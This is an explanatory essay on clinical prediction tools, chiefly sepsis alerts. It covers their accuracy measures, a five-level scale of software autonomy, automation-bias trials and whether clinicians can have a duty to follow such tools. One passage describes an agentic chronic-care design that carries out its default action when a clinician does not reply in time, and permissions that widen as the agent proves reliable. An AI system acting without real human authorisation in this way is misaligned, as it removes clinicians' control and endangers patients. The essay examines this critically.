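# Clinical Prediction Tools: Who Decides, and Whether to Use One Not Shown to Help Patients

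## What clinical prediction tools do and why they cause concern

A clinical prediction tool is software that uses a patient's recorded data to estimate something the staff do not yet know, such as whether she has a disease, how likely she is to get worse, or which treatment would suit her. The estimate may appear as a risk score, a marked region on a scan or a suggested diagnosis. Developers build these tools from data on earlier patients, usually with machine learning. Prediction tools are one kind of clinical decision support, a term for any software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient. Software that warns of drug interactions is also decision support, but it is not a prediction tool if it uses a fixed list rather than a model derived from data.

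### From a patient's data to somebody's action

A hypothetical 71-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. Her hospital uses a tool that predicts sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. Every hour, the software calculates a score between 0 and 100 from the pulse, temperature, blood pressure and latest blood results in her electronic record. At two in the afternoon, her score is 46. The software alerts her nurse because the hospital has set the alert threshold at 40. The nurse checks on her and calls a doctor, who may take blood cultures and start antibiotics, or may decide that pain explains her fast pulse and wait.

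Developers built the score, but someone at the hospital chose the threshold, or the vendor did if the hospital kept the default. That choice determines how many false alarms the ward accepts for each case the tool catches. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients like her develop sepsis. At a threshold of 40, the tool flags 135 of the 1,000, of whom 40 develop sepsis.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool leaves alone: 855 of 950, or 90%. Both sound good. The nurse, though, sees only the alerts, and what matters to her is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition. That is 40 of 135, or 30%. Seven alerts in ten are false. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other:

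| Alert at a score of | Septic patients flagged (of 50) | Other patients flagged (of 950) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25 | 19 | 50% | 98% | 57% |
| 40 | 40 | 95 | 80% | 90% | 30% |
| 25 | 45 | 190 | 90% | 80% | 19% |

Vendors and researchers often quote a single number instead, the area under the curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every threshold. Joining the three points in the table and the plot's bottom-left and top-right corners with straight lines gives an area of about 0.90. This means that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has about a 90% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not, counting a tie as half. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1.

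The area under the curve does not depend on the threshold, so it is useful for comparing models but of little use for running a ward. All three rows of the table have an area of 0.90, yet one produces 44 alerts and another 235. The area also does not reflect how common the condition is. On a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, the same tool at 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would raise 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, and the positive predictive value would fall to 7%.

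### Better predictions, better care, better health

All of these figures compare a score with what later turned out to be true, but they don't show what happened to the 40 patients the tool flagged correctly. Some may already have been on antibiotics because a nurse had noticed the problem. Others may have been treated an hour sooner, which may have mattered for some of them. Some of the 95 false alarms led to unnecessary antibiotics.

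Process measures record what clinicians do, such as how often they reach the correct diagnosis or how quickly they prescribe. Patient outcomes are what happens to the patient's health or life, including death, complications, symptoms and quality of life. An accurate tool may not change what clinicians do, and even if it does, patient outcomes may not improve. In Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta mentions a 2026 Kenyan trial in which AI improved diagnoses without significantly reducing treatment failure.

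### Where support ends

The sepsis tool advises, and a person acts. Other software goes further. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint article in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, set out five levels of autonomy. They classify a single task together with its action, as a hospital has set it up, so one product can sit at two levels at once. Existing and proposed systems fit the levels roughly like this:

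- A0, informational support. The software shows facts and recommends nothing. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) gives the example of a device that displays blood pressure trends for a clinician to review.
- A1, advisory decision support. The software offers a judgement about the patient, as the sepsis alert does.
- A2, human-confirmed execution. The software prepares something that will take effect once a clinician approves it, such as a drafted set of orders for blood tests and antibiotics.
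- A3, bounded delegated action. The software acts inside limits without anyone approving each action. UpDoc, which US regulators cleared in 2025, gives insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes within targets and limits that clinicians set.
- A4, adaptive autonomous management. The software manages care over time and the range of what it may do can itself change. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) proposes such an agent for chronic disease, with permissions that widen as it proves reliable.

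Liu and Liu mark two boundaries on this scale. At A2, the software starts to prepare actions that the hospital's systems could carry out, and a clinician must knowingly authorise each one for the particular patient. At A3, that authorisation is no longer required. If "support" means information or advice, it strictly includes only A0 and A1. A2 is a mixed case, because approving a ready-made order takes less effort than writing a different one, but nothing reaches the patient until a clinician has agreed to it for her, whereas A3 is no longer support. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, likewise treats drafting an order set for approval and placing the order autonomously as different levels of agency.

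Officials in Utah have drawn much the same line. Under their draft law of November 2026, described in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a system counts as assistive if it takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's affirmative decision. Systems that act first and are reviewed later under an approved protocol fall into a separate class, as do those that treat or prescribe with no meaningful review. Clinicians seem to recognise the distinction too. The physicians and nurses interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* distinguished, unprompted, between tools they consult and systems to which they would hand over parts of a workflow.

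Some designs make it hard to tell human approval from delegation. In the chronic-disease proposal, the software sends medium-risk actions to the clinician with a recommendation, and proceeds with its default if the clinician does not answer within a set time. By Liu and Liu's test this is delegation, even though it looks like human approval on an organisation chart, because a clinician who does not answer has not authorised the action for that patient.

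PHTI, which uses a similar scale, places most products on sale in the lower half of the range. It also holds that medicine will get the full value of AI only by moving toward greater autonomy. Liu and Liu disagree, or at least do not assume this. They treat greater autonomy as optional and think a task may properly stay at A1 or A2.

### Fifty years of advice from computers

In 1971 a system for diagnosing abdominal pain went into use at the University of Leeds. It reportedly made the correct diagnosis in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the clinicians. Around the same time, Harry Pople and Jack Myers at the University of Pittsburgh were building INTERNIST-I, an expert system, which is a program that applies knowledge and rules obtained from specialists. By 1982 it had taken fifteen person-years of work and by some accounts covered 70 to 80% of the diagnoses in internal medicine. But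 a consultation took thirty to ninety minutes, and the first version left the physician little to do except type in findings. Its developers later mocked this as the "Greek Oracle" model, which was replaced by programs that offered suggestions for the doctor to evaluate.

Developers have since moved largely from hand-written rules to models learned from records and images, and in the past few years to language models, which can propose a diagnosis from a case described in ordinary prose. OpenAI's o1 series, now several generations old, outperformed physicians on a set of clinical reasoning tasks, according to TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical*. Gupta cites a 2026 study in Nature in which an autonomous system called MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 simulated cases, compared with 78.1% for physicians. That lead is slightly smaller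 than the Leeds system's, but the two were tested on entirely different cases, so comparing them reveals little about progress. A program can beat doctors at diagnosis and still be confined to a few places for decades, as the Leeds system and its successors were.

AI use is now widespread among US physicians. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 of them in early 2026. Its news story, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026), reports that 81% use AI, but the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gives 81% as the share reporting "awareness or use". That share includes 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered, while 72% had adopted at least one. Most of this use is for paperwork and reading. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising research and standards of care, while 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis.

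Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a US federal brief, that 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals had predictive AI built into the electronic record in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. About half of the hospitals answered the survey. Around nine in ten of the hospitals with these tools used them to predict how inpatients would fare or what risks they faced, and fewer than half used them to recommend treatments. The record system seems to matter a good deal, since 90% of hospitals using the market-leading vendor had predictive AI, compared with 50% of the rest. Of the hospitals with these tools, 82% had evaluated at least some of them for accuracy and 79% had done some evaluation or monitoring after installation. The brief doesn't report how many had checked whether patients did better. In a smaller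 survey of 43 health systems, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI use case all health systems are adopting*, many had adopted tools for sorting patients by risk, including tools for early sepsis detection, but only 38% reported a high level of success with them.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. It added ten in the first ten years after 1995 and 253 in 2024, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) put the total at about 1,450 in June 2026. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counted 1,614 after the agency's September update, none of them using generative AI. Being on the list does not necessarily mean that a device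 has been shown to help patients. Most of the devices came through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, rather than that patients live longer or suffer less. The list also omits many tools, because US law exempts some decision support from device regulation.

### Two concerns, and why they are separate

One concern is that a tool may come to decide a question about a patient, wholly or partly, while a clinician remains responsible for the result. This can clearly happen at A3, where nobody approves the individual action, but it can also happen at A1 if the doctor on the surgical ward gets used to accepting the score without checking it enough (automation bias).

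The other concern is that hospital policy, professional expectation or fear of blame obliges staff to use a tool that nobody has shown to help patients. Some of these tools have not been properly studied, and studies of others have not found an improvement. A hospital might reasonably treat the two kinds differently, but it has no evidence to support the obligation in either case.

A tool can raise either of these concerns without the other, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose the sepsis tool ordered antibiotics by itself and deaths on the ward fell. Patients would be better off, but the doctor would no longer make the decision. Some people expect much of medicine to go this way. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* reports on a 2026 viewpoint in JAMA whose authors argue that, in the cognitive parts of medicine, AI alone will probably do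 better than physicians, whether or not they use AI. Two of them, the head of a health company and the founder of a venture capital firm, may have a financial stake in the answer. If the viewpoint is right, the concern about benefit would disappear in those parts of medicine, but AI would completely displace physicians there.

A tool that the doctor is free to ignore can still fail to help patients. Suppose the tool is left as it was, and the alert for the 71-year-old arrives ten minutes after the nurse has phoned. The doctor reads it, agrees and carries on with what she was doing. She made every decision herself, but the patient gained nothing. If most true alerts go this way and the hospital requires someone to acknowledge all 135 alerts, the tool takes up staff time and helps nobody, even though the clinician stays fully in charge. The doctor's having the final word is therefore not evidence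 that a tool helps patients, nor does a good trial result show who is making the decisions.

When a tool does benefit patients, it is harder to say how much its displacement of doctors' judgement should matter. Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, argue that physicians have professional discretion only because it serves the patient's well-being and wishes, so a hospital may justifiably limit it if something else serves them better. On this view, a doctor has no complaint simply because a machine took over a judgement that used to be hers. That seems right about her professional standing, but it leaves out what happens to her when something goes wrong. A tool that improves results on average will still fail some patients, and she may have to answer for a decision she did not really make.

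## How a prediction takes over part of a clinical decision

By the time the sepsis alert for the 71-year-old reaches her nurse, other people have made several choices that affect her care, most of them before she fell ill. They chose what would count as sepsis, which data the software would read and how high a score must be to trigger an alert. A team can find out how much of a decision its own tool takes over by recording who made each of these choices and whether bedside staff can depart from it for a particular patient. If they can't, or if doing so is so difficult that nobody does, the staff no longer make that decision.

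### Six choices behind one alert

No single test settles whether a patient has sepsis, so a developer has to pick a definition that software can apply to records. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a widely used model from Epic, a company that sells electronic record systems. They applied three common definitions to the same 198,494 patient encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of encounters by the definition Epic had picked, and in 2.0% and 1.2% by the other two.

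Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that a patient meets that definition only if their condition worsens by a set amount and a clinician has ordered both a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose infection nobody suspected therefore doesn't count as septic. The model learns to predict sepsis partly as clinicians have recognised it in the past, so it learns their oversights too.

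Epic also chose the data. The model has 66 inputs, including age, diagnoses, blood results, medication and nurses' recorded assessments. The hospital matches each input to its own records and deals with gaps. At Mass General Brigham, a blank in the oxygen field counted as breathing ordinary air. Records rarely capture how a patient walks or answers a question. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, points out that physicians and nurses notice details like these that the models don't capture. Every 15 minutes the software turns its inputs into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

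Epic suggested a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of this model and lets each health system choose the final threshold. According to *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a review, that choice should depend on beds and staff as well as on accuracy. This makes sense, since an alert is useless if nobody has time to answer it. But a patient with a score of 30 may then get a visit from a nurse in one hospital and not in another, even if her condition is the same.

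Hospitals also differ in who gets the alert. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes an emergency department that sent its alerts to nurses, who decided whether to tell a physician and passed on about 55%. In the two emergency departments in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, the alert went to physicians. Some hospitals also let staff mute repeat alerts for a few hours, and Tuttle and colleagues warn that muting after an early false alarm can silence a later true one.

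The remaining choices are what the protocol requires after an alert and what it costs to do something else. *Alert to Action* describes how the Ochsner health system attached a checklist with a timer to its sepsis alerts. Suppose the 71-year-old's hospital goes further and brings in a new rule: after any alert, the nurse must take blood cultures unless a doctor agrees in writing that the patient doesn't need them. A team tracing the alert would then get something like this:

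| Choice | On this ward | Who made it | Room left to the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as sepsis | A definition computed from records | Developer | None |
| Which data go in | Pulse, temperature, blood pressure, blood results | Developer; the hospital matched the fields | None over the score, but they can weigh what else they see |
| Where the threshold lies | 40 | Hospital | None over the alert, but they can act without one |
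| Who gets the alert | The ward nurse | Hospital | She can involve a doctor |
| What must follow | Blood cultures | Hospital | A doctor can cancel them; the nurse can't |
| What an override costs | A phone call and a written agreement | Hospital | None |

Before the new rule, the nurse decided whether to call a doctor, and the doctor decided whether to order cultures. Now the cultures go ahead unless somebody stops them. The doctor still decides about antibiotics, so the rule has taken over only part of the woman's treatment. The software hasn't changed, and it is still A1 (advice) on Liu and Liu's scale of autonomy.

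### When advice becomes an order

Something similar happened to Adam Hart, an experienced nurse in Henderson, Nevada. According to Scientific American, the computer flagged an elderly woman for sepsis just after she arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted because of the alert, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* gives a different ending, in which the patient got a slow infusion of fluids, but in both versions the physician dropped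 the standard treatment. The hospital would not discuss the case and said that AI supports but does not supersede its staff's judgement.

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong about her patient and that the algorithm had not accounted for his leukaemia. She followed it anyway because she understood the rules to require the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override, and she thought she could be disciplined if she turned out to be mistaken. She drew his blood, which carried a risk of infection, and the test came back negative. *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of the Wall Street Journal's account, also reports the hospital's reply that the protocol is recommended but not required, and that nurses face no discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they do something blatantly against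 standards of care.

Most tests that follow a sepsis alert will be negative even when the alert is worth having, so the negative test doesn't prove that drawing blood was a mistake. The disagreement about the rules matters more. If the hospital is right, Beebe was free to refuse but didn't know it, and the patient's blood was still drawn. A team filling in the last row of the table should therefore read the policy and also ask the nurses what they think would happen to them if they overrode an alert.

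National Nurses United, a union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of those, 17% said they were allowed to override the algorithm, 31% said they weren't, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The union has a stake in the results because it is in dispute with hospitals over AI, and I would not be surprised if a random sample gave lower figures.

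Even when staff are allowed to override a prediction, the hospital can make that harder than accepting it. Accepting an alert may take one click, while rejecting it may take a typed reason and a call to a busy doctor. This difference matters more when staff are short of time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half of the alerts from its central monitoring team are false. He says staff must still assess every one, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser says that it tests and monitors its systems rigorously and that decisions stay with the care team.

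### Why clinicians accept wrong advice

A clinician may follow a tool's prediction even when no protocol requires it. One reason is anchoring, in which a first answer influences later judgement. A doctor who reads "sepsis likely" before she examines a patient may examine him carefully and still end up closer to a diagnosis of sepsis than she would have on her own. Another reason is automation bias, the tendency to check less when a tool has already given an answer.

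*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

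In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. On those figures, a tool that behaved like the biased model in about one case in five, and like the standard model in the rest, would leave accuracy unchanged.

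Language models can now give advice in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. If the whole difference came from the three cases with planted errors, scores on those cases were about 23 percentage points lower on average.

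The researchers attribute the loss to automation bias, but the trial can't quite show this because everyone in it worked with AI. Some of the gap may come from the other group being helped by correct advice. Jabbour and colleagues first measured how their clinicians did without AI, so the 11.3-point drop they found is relative to what those clinicians could do alone.

In a later trial of similar design, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians used ChatGPT-5.1, again with three planted errors. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on three other language models' ratings of the advice's accuracy. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other. The warning evidently helped, but a physician who follows the traffic light is still deferring to software.

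*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) found that its physicians handled bad advice much better. The researchers asked 228 US critical care physicians to plan the next four hours of treatment for patients with complicated sepsis, deciding how much fluid to give or remove and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. Each physician took four to six written cases, one of them without AI. In the others, the software displayed a single recommended treatment, a few options to consider or a few to avoid. Five specialists had already rated every possible plan without seeing the AI's advice.

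| Advice | Physicians chose a top-rated plan | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with working alone. But physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself, which was usually poor in these difficult cases. The share who chose exactly the recommended plan still rose from 8.0% without the advice to 26.8% with it, and by a similar amount whether the advice was good or bad. When the advice was poor, many others seem to have moved to a neighbouring plan, for example by keeping the recommended fluids and changing the drugs. These neighbouring plans were good much more often than plans further away. A few physicians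 wrote that the advice had made them think harder, and one felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

So a wrong suggestion can prompt clinicians to think, though it can also replace their thinking. Specialists treating a kind of patient they know well may be better able than a junior radiologist to improve on a suggestion. The specialists in this study also had no charge nurse telling them to follow the suggestion and no form to fill in if they didn't, so the study is a poor guide to what happens under a strict protocol.

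Clinicians who doubt a recommendation don't always reject it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) had 59 nurses and 9 physicians accept or reject advice on 21 short cases. The advice was deliberately wrong in 11 of them. Participants trusted the wrong advice less, by about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, but still accepted it half the time. The researchers recruited through a paid online panel and didn't verify anyone's credentials, so the exact figure deserves little weight. One group had 45 seconds per case and the other had no limit, but the groups also saw different cases, so the study can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

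### Reasons the clinician cannot give

Beebe told the Journal that when the algorithm flags a patient, "I can't know why. I just have to do it." A nurse who sees that an alert rests on a high white cell count can object that leukaemia explains the count. If she sees only a score, she can say only that she disagrees, and nobody can tell the patient why he needs the test. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 British clinicians about a proposed tool for choosing treatments. Nine said they would have more confidence in a recommendation that came with its rationale, and they also expected the rationale to help them explain the choice to patients.

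Experiments have found little evidence that clinicians decide better when the software displays its reasons. Jabbour and colleagues gave half of their clinicians image-based explanations alongside the predictions. The biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with explanations and 11.3 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding highlighted regions raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. A highlighted patch of lung shows the doctor where the software found something, but not whether the finding means pneumonia.

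Newer systems can display more than a patch. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested o3, an agentic OpenAI model from 2025 that runs its own searches and calculations, and let physicians see each step. Three physicians compared its answers to 315 difficult cases with images with those from the same model without tools and from an older model, and ranked the three by how willing they would be to adopt them. They preferred the agentic model's reasoning in 84% of cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines, although its final answer was right in only 35%.

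When the agentic model was wrong, physicians still ranked its answer first 23.9% of the time, only slightly less than the 27.4% for the version without tools. The researchers call this over-reliance, but the physicians had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong, so the figure probably overstates how often they would have acted on a wrong answer. The visible steps made a much bigger difference when the answer was right. Physicians failed to rank a correct answer first in 4.6% of cases with the agentic model and 52.9% without the tools. Doctors seem more willing to accept advice when they can follow the reasons for it, but they still have to check whether those reasons are good.

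### Rejecting advice that was right

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which a clinician rejects good advice because it comes from a machine or because the machine has been wrong before. Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study rejected 16.5% of the correct recommendations, although this includes some cases where no answer was recorded and the researchers counted a rejection. On a ward, algorithm aversion usually takes the form of alert fatigue, in which staff who have seen enough false alarms stop reading the alerts, including the true ones.

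An experiment on diagnosing ear infections suggests that the same groups can trust AI advice both too much and too little. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, medical students and the least experienced physicians were the most likely to follow the AI when it was wrong and also the most likely to stick to a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right. They lacked the ability to tell good advice from bad, so telling them to trust the AI less would have reduced the first error but made the second more common.

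Reliance also changes with use, as people can come to rely less on a tool after an early mistake or stop checking it after a long run of correct answers. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. Most of the experiments above took a single sitting, so they provide little evidence of how a nurse will respond to alerts after seeing hundreds of them.

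### What clinicians want to keep for themselves

Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, interviewed 25 physicians and 36 nurses in intensive care. The clinicians were happy to let software take over the monitoring of vital signs completely, provided it was reliable enough that they didn't have to watch it as well. They welcomed help with diagnosis and prescribing but wanted to keep the final decision, citing patients' safety rather than their own standing. A sepsis alert looks like monitoring, but when a protocol attaches a treatment to it, the alert becomes part of the decision they wanted to keep.

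Cooper and colleagues heard much the same in Britain, where 16 of the 20 participants wanted an experienced clinician and an informed patient to oversee any decision. Yet one GP expected to trust the tool and said "I don't double check it", because checking would remove its value. It's true that a tool can't save much time if the doctor repeats all of its work, but she has to repeat some of it to have real control over the decision. Three of the 20 also worried about their legal position if they did not follow a recommendation, which would push them toward accepting it.

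### Signs that the tool has taken over

An override rate near zero is the easiest sign to look for, but the team needs to compare it with how often the tool is wrong, because staff would have little to override if the tool were almost always right. On the 71-year-old's ward, 95 of every 135 alerts are false. Any careful doctor would still treat some of those 95 patients because they look ill, so there should be fewer than 95 overrides. But if 130 of the 135 patients get antibiotics, the doctors are probably adding little judgement of their own.

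A firmer test is to record, before the clinician sees the output, what she would do without it, then record the output and what she did. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, recommends this and advises teams to count changes from right to wrong as well as useful corrections. Few wards could do this for every patient, but a sample would be enough to reveal a pattern. The review also recommends that staff document their overrides. If only overrides need a note, though, the paperwork will discourage them, so it may be better to ask for the same short note whether or not the clinician follows the output.

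Other signs need no special records:

- The notes give the score as the only reason for a treatment.
- Staff wait for an alert before acting on a patient who already looks ill. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Michigan, told the Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations.
- Nurses can't say who may override an alert, or give different answers.
- Treatment follows the threshold. If the hospital lowers it from 40 to 25, alerts rise from 135 to 235 per 1,000 patients. If antibiotic courses rise by nearly as much while the patients are no sicker than before, whoever set the threshold is now deciding who gets antibiotics.

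## Whether clinicians can have a duty to use or follow a tool

Some people would see nothing wrong with a ward where treatment follows the tool's threshold. If the tool is right more often than the doctors, they would say, the doctors ought to give way to it. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Clinicians owe their patients the best care available.
2. For some task, such as recognising sepsis, the tool is more accurate than the clinician.
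3. So the clinician must use the tool for that task.
4. When she and the tool disagree, she must defer to it, which means adopting its output in place of her own judgement.

### The missing premise

Step 2 is sometimes true. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* describes a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1-preview received the triage notes of 76 real emergency patients in Boston. The model reached the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two attending doctors. A reply to the argument therefore shouldn't depend on doctors being better at diagnosis.

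Step 3 follows from step 2 only with a further premise, that the tool's greater accuracy will make this patient better off. For the 71-year-old on the surgical ward, that is true only if the tool is more accurate for patients like her, its answer reaches the staff in time to change what they do, and the change helps her more than false alarms, needless drugs and demands on her nurse's attention harm her.

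Even the claim that a tool is more accurate than doctors depends on what information the doctors had. Bjerring and Busch's *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* cites a system for reading retinal scans that had an error rate of 5.5%, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists. The gap narrowed considerably once the clinicians also had the patient histories and notes they normally use.

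### Using, consulting and following

"Must use" can mean three different things. A duty to use a tool is an obligation to adopt it, a duty to consult it is an obligation to look at its output for a particular patient, and a duty to follow it is an obligation to act on that output. Each needs its own evidence:

| Duty | On the surgical ward | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| To use | The hospital installs the sepsis tool | Patients do better on wards that have it than on wards that don't |
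| To consult | The doctor reads the score before deciding about antibiotics | Patients do better when doctors read it, by enough to justify the time |
| To follow | The doctor gives antibiotics whenever the tool recommends them | Patients do better when doctors obey than when they read the score and make up their own minds |

Suppose a trial finds fewer deaths on wards with the tool, where doctors ignored half of its alerts. That is a good reason to install the tool, but no reason to require doctors to follow it, because they may have been right to ignore those alerts.

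The duty doctors already have to seek a second opinion in some cases is an imperfect basis for a duty to consult a prediction tool. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* calls treating the tool as a second opinion the peer model, in which clinician and algorithm answer the same question and someone then balances the two answers. But a doctor usually asks a colleague because she is in doubt, while software, as *When the Algorithm Speaks First* points out, produces a prediction for every case before she asks. A duty to consult it therefore takes up time even when she has no doubts, and reading the prediction before she forms her own view may anchor her judgement.

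The case for a duty to follow is better than many doctors might like, at least for yes-or-no questions. Take 1,000 hypothetical patients. The tool is right about 900 of them and the doctor about 800:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 740 | 160 |
| Tool wrong | 60 | 40 |

The doctor and the tool disagree about 220 patients, and the tool is right about 160 of those, or 73%. If the doctor always defers to the tool, she will be right 900 times. She can do better only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it. For example, if she overrules it 40 times and is right in 30 of those cases, she will be right 920 times.

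Whether clinicians can pick their cases that well seems to depend on who they are and what they are deciding. The least experienced doctors in the ear infection experiment couldn't tell good advice from bad, while the critical care physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study improved on poor advice. A doctor with no special knowledge of the patient should probably lean toward a tool that is more accurate than she is. But this applies only to what she believes, not to what she does, because the calculation counts every error equally and missing sepsis is usually worse than taking an unnecessary blood culture.

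### Deferring, overruling or asking a colleague

Bjerring and Busch assume a future system that is more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than any practitioner. They argue that a GP who is unsure about a scan should adopt the opinion of an expert scan reader, because the expert is more reliable. If the system is more reliable than the expert, the expert should adopt its conclusion for the same reason. They call this a prima facie epistemic obligation, a duty about what to believe that holds unless something outweighs it. A doctor's practical know-how might outweigh it if nobody can encode it in software, and so might a patient's right to refuse AI-assisted care.

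They also think that deferring can undermine patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and deliberate together. If the system is a black box, meaning that people can't meaningfully understand how it reaches its output, the doctor can't give the patient the reasons for that output. She can then meet her epistemic obligation only by violating the ideals of patient-centred care, and Bjerring and Busch don't try to resolve that conflict.

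Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, compare this with a milder view from Grote and Berens (2020). In their example, a dermatologist and an algorithm classify the same skin lesion differently and are about equally confident. Philosophers call this peer disagreement, which *The Deception of Certainty* explains as a dispute between equally competent parties about the same proposition. Grote and Berens find it hard to say how much weight the doctor should give an output whose basis she can't inspect. But they think deferring can be reasonable, because the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. These experts in effect outnumber the doctor, although none of them has examined her patient.

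Official guidance mostly emphasises the power to overrule a tool. Under the EU's AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The World Health Organization and the AMA have made similar recommendations, though the AMA allows a few exceptions. Pozzi and colleagues object that such guidance doesn't tell a doctor when to overrule, and that overruling can also do harm. Their example is the 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, an English theme park, where five people were seriously injured after someone overrode a computerised safety system. They know of little documentation of similar harm in medicine and think the question has been studied too little.

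Clinicians may also have less power over the final decision than they appear to. Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, suspects that the computer's output will often determine the final decision because of commercial interests, the complexity of the systems and automation bias.

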